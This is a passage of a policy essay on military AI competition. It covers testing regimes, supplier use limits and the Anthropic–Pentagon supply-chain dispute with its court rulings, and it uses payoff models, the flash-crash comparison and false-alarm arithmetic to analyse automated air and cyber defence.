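These models assume that safety work slows development, but in engineering it often doesn't, because a fault is quicker to fix in a prototype than in ten thousand drones that troops already have. American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that ran too deep and often failed to explode. The Navy had hardly tested it with live warheads, mainly to save money, and took almost two years to fix it. More testing in the 1930s would have given the United States a working torpedo sooner.

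Safety work can also improve a weapon's performance by making it more reliable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons why competition need not reduce safety. To include this in the two-team model, let b be the share of the performance lost to safety that a team regains through reliability, so that its score is c − (1 − b)s. By the same steps as before, the leader can now maintain safety of D/((1 − b)e). With D = 0.2, e = 1 and b = 0.5, that is 0.4 instead of 0.2. If b reaches 1, safety no longer lowers a team's score and the race does no harm.

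I would expect b to be high for some failures and low for others.

Commanders care a great deal about drones that crash or missiles that hit their own side, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. They have less to gain from learning how often the software mistakes a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher, or how an autonomous ship would react to a rival's autonomous ship in a crisis. Competition may therefore improve testing for crashes and friendly fire while eroding testing for mistaken targets and crisis behavior, which matters more for civilians and for escalation.

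A race in military AI may also have no finish. If armed forces keep adopting new versions for decades, a state that loses a few months to testing can make them up later, so losing a round is less damaging than it is in the models. But the pressure to hurry never ends either. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race without a finish and find that rivals may slow down voluntarily if the danger is high enough. Some people expect the first country with AI far more capable than humans to dominate the rest, which would give the race a finish. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that this belief could set off a race to the bottom on safety, though they think China does not yet seem intent on such a race.

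### How the United States tests and approves weapons

Major American weapons go through two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees the operational tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. By law, a major programme cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. But the director cannot veto a weapon, and many cheap drones and software tools are too small to count as major programmes.

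Autonomous weapons require an extra review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Gubrud (2015), the original 2012 version required three senior officials to certify that a weapon met the directive's criteria before development and again before fielding. They could approve lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could waive the certification for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, were exempt.

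The directive bans no type of weapon, as Lawfare points out, although many people inside and outside the Pentagon have thought it does. The January 2023 revision kept the senior review and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through it. Breaking Defense reported that experts saw no major new limits in the revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it is.

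The review also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreed definition. Suppose one program finds a target, another ranks it, and a third assigns an ordinary missile to it. Each part on its own may not count as an autonomous weapon, even if the people involved do little more than click. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain as a single weapon system.

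The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. One aim of the memorandum is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted in a press release from the Office of Senator Gallego. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that rewriting the directive quickly could endanger American and allied troops, and asked how Hegseth would address the risks if the rewrite compressed testing. But the memorandum also orders standard methods for testing high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Such methods could make tests both faster and better.

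*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's process for buying software requires a test strategy. But the instructions specific to AI, such as how to measure a system whose answers vary or how to define the conditions in which it works, come from supplementary guidance. A programme manager in a hurry can probably neglect guidance more easily than a core requirement.

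In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, on the grounds that much of its work was redundant. The fiscal 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It is hard to say how much competition with China contributed to these cuts, since the administration was also cutting staff across the government in 2025.

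### The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for "an ‘AI-first’ warfighting force across all components", as quoted in Quaranto's Kroc Institute essay. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to fielding AI. It set up a board that can waive internal requirements unless a law imposes them, and it aims to give the forces new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth accepts in the strategy that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than using AI that does not behave quite as intended.

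The strategy also requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association took this to mean that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints. Thirty days leaves little time for operational testing. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon move more slowly, trying a model in realistic operations only after it has looked reliable and controllable in developmental tests, and then expanding those trials step by step.

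The Pentagon's argument for speed, that delay also kills people, is a serious one. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and troops at other bases face the same threat while officials review defences against it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the task force responsible for these defences would not tolerate "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat changes so quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Software also goes out of date. Drone makers in Ukraine change their products within weeks, so by the end of a year-long test, the drone being tested would no longer work against Russian jamming.

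Suppose a drone defence would save two lives a month but has a fault that will eventually kill ten people. A three-month test that finds the fault is worth doing, because six people die during the delay but ten are saved. With a six-month test, twelve people die during the delay, which is more than the test saves. The argument for speed is therefore strongest for defences that troops need now, and for tests that take long and find little. It is weaker for an autonomous weapon meant for a possible war with China, because a few months' delay in peacetime may cause no deaths. Delays and faults may also endanger different people. Commanders who want a weapon quickly have good reason to weigh the danger to their own troops, but the civilians whom a fault might kill have no say in the decision.

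### Independent testing with power to delay

One remedy is to let an independent tester delay a weapon until it passes. A tester whose career does not depend on the weapon has less reason to explain away bad results. The Navy bureau that designed the Mark 14 torpedo, for example, blamed crews for the torpedo's failures and accepted that it ran too deep only after submariners ran their own tests.

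The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would write the review of autonomous weapons into law, so a defence secretary could no longer change it alone. It would make the test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which would help to show whether faster fielding causes more accidents. But the office would do this extra work with half its former staff. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI gets cheaper, people's limited time to check it becomes the bottleneck, and competition then pushes companies to deploy systems that nobody has verified. They write about the economy, but long queues at the test office would similarly push commanders to ask for waivers.

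A rule that binds only one side can also backfire. In the two-team model with D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2. If a law requires the leader to choose 0.3, the rival can win with safety just under 0.1, so the leader loses and a disaster becomes more likely. If the law required 0.5, the rival could win with just under 0.3, which is safer than the 0.2 chosen without a law, but few governments would accept losing. The problem disappears if testing improves the weapon or barely slows development.

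The tester's power to delay deployment would probably work best with short deadlines for the tester, enough staff to meet them, and small early deployments under close supervision while testing continues. Urgent defences would need a waiver, and Congress could require the secretary to report each waiver and let it expire after a few months. The tester would also have to review major software updates, since an update can change what a weapon does as much as a new design can. None of this needs China's agreement, so the United States could start at once. These measures would reduce accidents and mistaken attacks, but they would not prevent deliberate killing with reliable weapons.

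## How companies compete for military contracts

The Pentagon buys frontier models from private companies, and a company can attach conditions to what it sells. It might forbid the use of its model in autonomous weapons because it thinks the model makes too many mistakes. Competition between suppliers makes such conditions hard to keep.

### One main buyer and several sellers

Most American companies that build military AI have one main customer, the Department of War. A drone maker that turns the department down can sell to allied armies, but they buy far less, and it cannot sell to China. Frontier AI companies depend less on the department because most of their customers are civilians.

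The department can choose between several suppliers. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in July 2025. Each company's models can summarise intelligence reports or write code, so each company knows the department could replace it with another. Secrecy adds to the department's bargaining power, because the public rarely sees the terms of classified work and a supplier may not know what its rivals have accepted.

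Investment in defence technology is booming, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper from the London research institute Chatham House. By some estimates, defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion from venture capital funds between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Five new funds that specialise in defence technology opened in Europe that year, bringing the total to 13. American investment is still about three times that of the European NATO members combined.

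Bego attributes the investment boom largely to the promise of government spending and to interest in what AI can do in battle. The investment therefore reflects what investors expect governments to buy, and is weak evidence of how well the products work. It also gives more people a reason to want military demand to grow, since a fund that paid for a drone factory in 2025 could lose money if defence budgets shrink in 2028.

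Bego sees some benefits, such as smaller countries depending less on American and Chinese suppliers, but warns that close ties between AI companies and armed forces could deepen distrust between states. If Google's engineers advise the Pentagon, for example, Chinese planners have more reason to treat Google's civilian research as military preparation.

### A model of use limits

Suppose two equally good suppliers compete for a contract worth V, and each decides whether to keep its limits on how the buyer may use its model. The buyer prefers a model without limits. If both firms keep their limits, or both drop them, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth V/2 on average. If only one drops them, it wins the contract. A firm that drops its limits also loses R, which includes staff who resign, customers who leave, and the value its leaders place on the limits.

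| Payoff to a firm | Rival keeps its limits | Rival drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its limits** | V/2 | 0 |
| **Drops its limits** | V − R | V/2 − R |

A firm that drops its limits gains V/2 and loses R, whatever its rival does. Firms therefore keep their limits only if R is larger than V/2. With V = $200 million and R = $60 million, they face the same prisoner's dilemma as states. Both drop their limits and each expects $40 million, although each would have expected $100 million if both had kept them.

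More suppliers make it harder for all of them to keep their limits. With four, each expects $50 million if all keep their limits, and the first to drop them gains another $150 million, so all four keep them only if R exceeds $150 million. But the last firm gains only $50 million by following the other three. If R is between $50 million and $150 million, some firms drop their limits and others keep them. The actual pressure is somewhat weaker than in the model, because the Pentagon often signs several suppliers at once instead of giving everything to the first that drops its limits.

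A supplier that the buyer cannot replace wins V with or without limits, so it keeps its limits even if R is small. The buyer has to accept them or do without the product, though it can look for a replacement, which may take months, or threaten a penalty P. Under that threat, an irreplaceable supplier keeps its limits only if R exceeds P. If a rival can do the work and has already dropped its limits, R has to exceed V/2 + P.

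In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on drone video for Project Maven, and some resigned. Google gave up the contract after what Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* calls a damaging internal fight, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Maven continued with other suppliers, including Palantir, so the protest mostly changed which companies did the work. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025, a year after OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" from its terms of service.

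### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave military users more freedom than commercial customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and after 18 months of vetting it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance.

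In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then made "any lawful use" a condition of every AI contract.

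Anthropic had some leverage because, in February, Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. In the model's terms, Claude was irreplaceable only until the Pentagon could bring in a rival. The Pentagon was already negotiating with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and xAI accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level. A participant told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for those talks.

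Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

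Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly finalised its own deal for classified work the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

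Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo. The two sides did not reach an agreement. By 1 May the Pentagon had announced seven agreements with other suppliers for lawful use of their technology.

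Anthropic presented evidence that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the loss from the designation could be far larger than the loss of that contract. Anthropic's leaders must have valued the limits very highly, doubted that Hegseth would carry out the threat, or expected a court to stop him. Any supplier thinking of refusing the same terms now has to consider that penalty.

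### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters, each under a different law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One relied on the older law, Section 3252 of Title 10, and Anthropic challenged the use of that law before Lin in California. The other relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies challenge exclusions under that act directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

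On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would do that. It had insisted on its terms openly, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

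On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary, so it is easier to apply to an American company. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing military operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, regardless of the company's opinions on AI regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

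Lin gave such incidents less weight. In one, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive asked about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

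The judges also disagreed about how far courts should defer to the government on national security. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas later wrote the majority opinion, which leaves the president and the secretary to balance the risks. At the hearing, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that she dissented because she did not think the 2018 act allows the government to blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its own restrictions.

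Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated business with military contractors, while the D.C. Circuit's keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

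### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has a strong democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If each supplier set its own limits, a commander might also have to check several sets of rules during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit, which would be unworkable in air defence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

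Suppliers can answer that they often know better than the customer where a product fails. A manufacturer that knows its helicopter's rotor cracks under heavy loads is right not to sell the helicopter for heavy lifting. Amodei made a similar argument about Claude and autonomous warfare, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. "Lawful use" is also a weak safeguard for autonomous weapons, because no American law bans them and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

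Suppose an autonomous system could stop a swarm of attacking drones but might, very rarely, fire on a civilian airliner. The supplier may be best placed to estimate how often that would happen, but it has no special authority to decide whether the protection is worth the risk, which is a political judgement. Anthropic's position on autonomous warfare was fairly defensible because it rested mostly on reliability, which a supplier may be best placed to assess. Its ban on mass surveillance was more of a political judgement, but the argument that elected leaders should decide how forces fight hardly applies there, because the ban restricts what the government does to its own citizens.

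An elected government can decide how its forces fight without being entitled to any particular company's product. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. But if a supplier withdraws a product from vital systems in wartime, people could die before a replacement is ready. A long notice period would solve much of that problem. A penalty far beyond losing the contract is harder to justify without evidence of sabotage, because it makes other suppliers less willing to report that their products are unsafe for some uses.

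### What the other contracts contain

OpenAI describes limits much like Anthropic's. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. It is odd that the Pentagon would accept these limits from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for requesting them. Perhaps OpenAI's limits only repeat existing law and policy, and would loosen whenever the policy did. Or perhaps, as Lin concluded, the Pentagon mainly wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its criticism.

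The Intercept sued for the contracts of all four companies and obtained more than 400 pages, but they do not settle the question. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The pages from Google and xAI contain no such section, though the government has not yet released their contracts for classified networks. Two documents show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

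The contracts involve more than selling software. OpenAI's engineers can work inside the military's combatant commands. The companies may receive briefings on missions, threats and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and in return they advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. Google was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this closeness casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. She noted that they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" long before they spoke of firm red lines. But that term can include uncrewed supply boats, so its use in the contracts does not show that any company broke its word. Companies also differ in the work they seek. Axios reported that when the Pentagon held a contest for autonomous drone software, xAI bid directly, while OpenAI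 offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions.

Even a clear limit is hard to enforce on a classified network. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means to enforce its usage policy there. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed schoolchildren in Iran, he said he did not know. OpenAI's embedded engineers may let it see more of how the military uses its model, but they are also there to help the military use it. The limits in these contracts therefore depend mostly on the military choosing to honor them.

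### Do suppliers exaggerate threats?

The contracts also required all four companies to forecast risks from future AI. A company that sells AI and advises the buyer on how much AI it needs has a conflict of interest. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies have so far given little evidence for their forecasts and tend to stress risks that benefit them, such as "a purported AI arms race".

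The contracts are good evidence of a conflict of interest, but Khlaaf's claim that the forecasts are skewed is harder to check. The public cannot see the forecasts made for the Pentagon or compare them with what happened later. The companies' public statements do not all favour more military spending. For example, OpenAI's paper on international security cites warnings that AI could make it politically easier to go to war.

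The American overestimate of Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s is an earlier example of an error that suited those who made it. Air Force intelligence gave higher figures than Army and Navy intelligence did, and the Air Force stood to receive most of the new American missiles. However, the Air Force is an armed service, not a company, and it may have believed its own figures.

The effect of lobbying is even harder to establish. American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not what their lobbyists say about China, so nobody can tell from spending figures whether a company exaggerated a threat or changed anyone's mind. Companies' access to officials is easier to observe. For example, Hegseth put Musk and Luckey in charge of a project on the future of warfare. The industry does not always side with the Pentagon. TechNet and three other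 technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of OpenAI and Google employees, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The Pentagon could test whether its suppliers exaggerate threats by asking the same questions of analysts who have no financial interest in the answers. If it kept both sets of forecasts and published how accurate each was after a few years, Congress would know whose warnings to discount.

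### How procurement could change

Congress could write limits on military AI into law. In the two-firm model, a law that binds every supplier removes the gain from dropping limits, so each firm can expect V/2 without losing R. A law would also answer the democratic argument, since elected legislators would make the decision. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would probably be the easier of Anthropic's two limits to enact, because it would do little to weaken the United States in a war with China. Commanders will resist a ban on autonomous weapons if they expect to face an enemy that uses them. Under either law, someone with a security clearance, such as an inspector general, would need to check that the military obeys it.

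The Pentagon could also set the same contract terms for all suppliers. The "any lawful use" clause is already one such term, but it ends competition over limits on use by removing the limits. A better clause could require suppliers to disclose known failures, require the Pentagon to run its own tests before using a model in a way the supplier thinks unsafe, and set a notice period for ending the service. Suppliers would have trouble agreeing on terms themselves, because competitors who jointly refuse a customer's terms may break antitrust law. A future defence secretary could drop the new clause unless Congress required it.

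Publishing the terms would make it more expensive for a company to drop its limits. A company that drops them in secret loses R only if the news gets out. If the probability of that is q, the company keeps its limits only if qR exceeds V/2. With V = $200 million, R = $150 million and q = 0.5, the expected cost of dropping them is $75 million and the gain is $100 million, so the company drops them. If the contract is public, the cost is the full $150 million, which exceeds the gain, so the company keeps them. The Pentagon could publish the rules on use while withholding technical details and operational plans. Publication would do less good if staff and customers no longer object to military work, and some customers may even prefer a supplier that gives the military whatever it asks for.

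These reforms would help less if the government could still blacklist a company for refusing its terms. Congress could limit this by reserving the supply-chain label for cases of sabotage, deception or foreign control. The Pentagon could still buy from other companies. Protecting suppliers' right to restrict how their models are used would probably not reduce violence much by itself, because the armed forces can build autonomous weapons with narrow software from other companies. It would be more useful for keeping general models out of tasks that their makers consider unsafe, at least until the Pentagon has tested them properly.

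## How automated threat response shortens the time to decide

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits partly because there is no time to ask a supplier for permission during an air attack. Often there is no time to ask a commander either, so armed forces allowed machines to fire in air defence long before modern AI. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that, like the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles can engage targets without a person firing each shot.

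### From detection to response

Missile, drone and cyber defence go through the same four steps: detection, classification, decision and response. An error at one step carries over to the next unless someone catches it.

Attacks are hard to detect when they look like ordinary activity. A small drone can resemble a large bird on radar, so defenders add cameras and microphones. An intruder who logs in to a computer network with a stolen password looks like an employee. AI can find faint patterns in such data and combine readings from several sensors faster than a person could. It tends to fail on things that were missing from its training examples, such as a new type of drone, and it can raise false alarms about a flock of birds or an employee who logs in from abroad.

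Aegis and Patriot classify an object by its location, speed and electronic emissions, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. They also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically unless their equipment is broken. Machine learning can add clues such as an object's shape in a camera image, though an enemy who knows which clues matter can build decoys to match. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

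At the decision step, AI can rank threats, for example by working out which ten of fifty incoming drones are heading for a fuel depot. Patriot and Aegis let commanders choose how much authority to give the system. Operators can identify and engage targets by hand, or let the system pick out threats and then fire themselves. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets preset criteria, while operators supervise and can intervene.

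Requiring a person to approve each shot can fail if approving becomes a habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that halted so often, and with such unhelpful error messages, that its operators learned to press a key to continue. One operator unknowingly gave repeated overdoses by doing this. A soldier who clears hundreds of false drone alerts a night could pick up the same habit.

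An automated response may be a missile, a jamming signal or a command that disconnects a computer. AI can steer a cheap interceptor drone into its target or shut out an intruder within seconds. Even a response to a real attack can do harm, since a damaged drone may fall on an apartment block and jamming can cut off the defender's own drones. It makes sense to let software disconnect computers well before letting it fire missiles, because a computer disconnected by mistake can go back online in minutes, but nobody can undo a missile strike on an airliner.

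### How speed drives automation

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a low-flying missile 27 km away, about where it comes over the horizon. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in 90 seconds. If the crew need 10 seconds to detect and classify it, and their interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach it, they have 60 seconds to decide. A missile three times as fast arrives in 30 seconds and leaves them no time to decide, because the other steps still take 30 seconds.

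Automation can recover some of that time. If software detects and classifies the fast missile in 2 seconds, the crew have 8 seconds to decide. The attacker can then buy an even faster missile, or fire twelve at once so that the crew must make twelve decisions in those 8 seconds. The defender's obvious response is to let the software decide too. Both sides then have less control over what happens, as Scharre warned.

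The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined this problem in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". GovAI's talk summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, emphasizes that autonomous weapons may operate faster and that people may have less control over the weapons' choices in battle. In a crisis, speed could tempt a state to strike first, because the side that waits might lose before it can respond. But according to Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, Horowitz also thought leaders might hesitate if they doubted their own weapons or did not know how a rival's were programmed to react. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that Horowitz saw another reason for caution, because a country fighting at machine speed can lose faster as well as win faster.

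American commanders put a high value on speed. In September 2026 General Dan Caine, the top US officer, said that future advantage will go to the side that can see, understand, "decide first, and act first" (Harper 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). A Chinese planner who agrees also has a reason to automate. But faster decisions help only where deciding is the slow step. A tank column needs hours to reach the front whether its orders took a second or a minute to write. The pressure to automate is therefore strongest in missile defence, electronic warfare and cyber operations.

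### Could there be a flash war?

Scharre also worries that automated forces could trigger each other's responses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared this "flash war" to flash crashes in financial markets, where programs trade too quickly for people to intervene.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. A large fund had used a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of futures, contracts tied to share prices. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. Fast-trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Chicago exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

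The crash shows that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, even if each follows its instructions. Something similar could happen between armed forces. Suppose two automated systems each answer an attack with 20% more force than they received. After ten exchanges, the force is about six times its original level. At one exchange an hour, commanders have ten hours to notice and stop it, while at one a second they have ten seconds. The rules of response matter as much as the speed, because if each system answers with 20% less force, the fighting fades to about a tenth of its original level after ten exchanges.

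In other ways the comparison is weak. Trading programs can deal with each other thousands of times a second at almost no cost, whereas missiles take minutes to arrive and are in limited supply, so a flash war with physical weapons would probably unfold more slowly than a flash crash. It might also be harder to stop. Traders help a market recover because they make money by buying when prices are too low, but a commander under attack has no such incentive to de-escalate. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of a market's circuit breakers. No one has the authority to pause two rival armies the way an exchange can pause every trader at once. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that without a way to halt escalation on all sides, human involvement may only delay it.

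No war is known to have started or escalated this way, and the closest examples are much smaller. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot radars locked on to allied aircraft so often that aircrews had to take evasive action, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. An American F-16 pilot mistook one Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. The exchange ended there, probably because both sides belonged to the same coalition and could talk to each other.

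History also gives some reason to doubt that fast weapons start wars by themselves. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge found that Cold War technologies rarely created a reason to escalate. More often, as Grauer summarises her argument, they sped up escalation that had political or military causes. However, few Cold War weapons chose their own targets, so her cases may understate the risk of escalation between automated forces.

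### Why most alarms can be false

A flash war could begin with a response to an attack that never happened. Even a very accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare.

Suppose a warning system checks the sky a million times and only one check coincides with a real attack. The system detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.01% of the other checks. It will almost certainly detect the attack, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms, so any given alarm has about a 1% chance of being real.

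A second sensor of the same quality helps if its errors are independent of the first's. The chance that both raise a false alarm on the same check is then 0.01% of 0.01%, or one in 100 million.

| System | Attacks detected | False alarms per million checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99.9% | 100 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 99.9% | 10 | 9% |
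| Two independent sensors that must agree | 99.8% | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two sensors that must agree, with 1% of each one's false alarms affecting both | 99.8% | 1 | 50% |

Requiring a second sensor to confirm an alarm leads to very few extra missed attacks, but that sensor has to be independent of the first. If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, such as unusual weather or a flaw in shared software, half of the confirmed alarms are false. Two AI models trained on the same data might easily share more errors than that. A person can serve as the second check only if they use other information or real judgement.

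An alarm is also more likely to be real when the risk of attack is higher. If tension rises until one check in 10,000 happens during a real attack, half of the single sensor's alarms are real. It is reasonable to take alarms more seriously in a crisis, but false alarms also become more dangerous then.

### The Patriot, the Vincennes and the Soviet satellites

In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. The battery that hit the Tornado had classified it as an incoming missile, and the crew followed the system's recommendation, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The National Interest reports that British investigators blamed the Tornado's faulty identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, while an unofficial account attributed the shootdown to Patriot's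 classification. Both explanations may be right, because when an aircraft does not answer an IFF query, the system has to classify it by its flight path.

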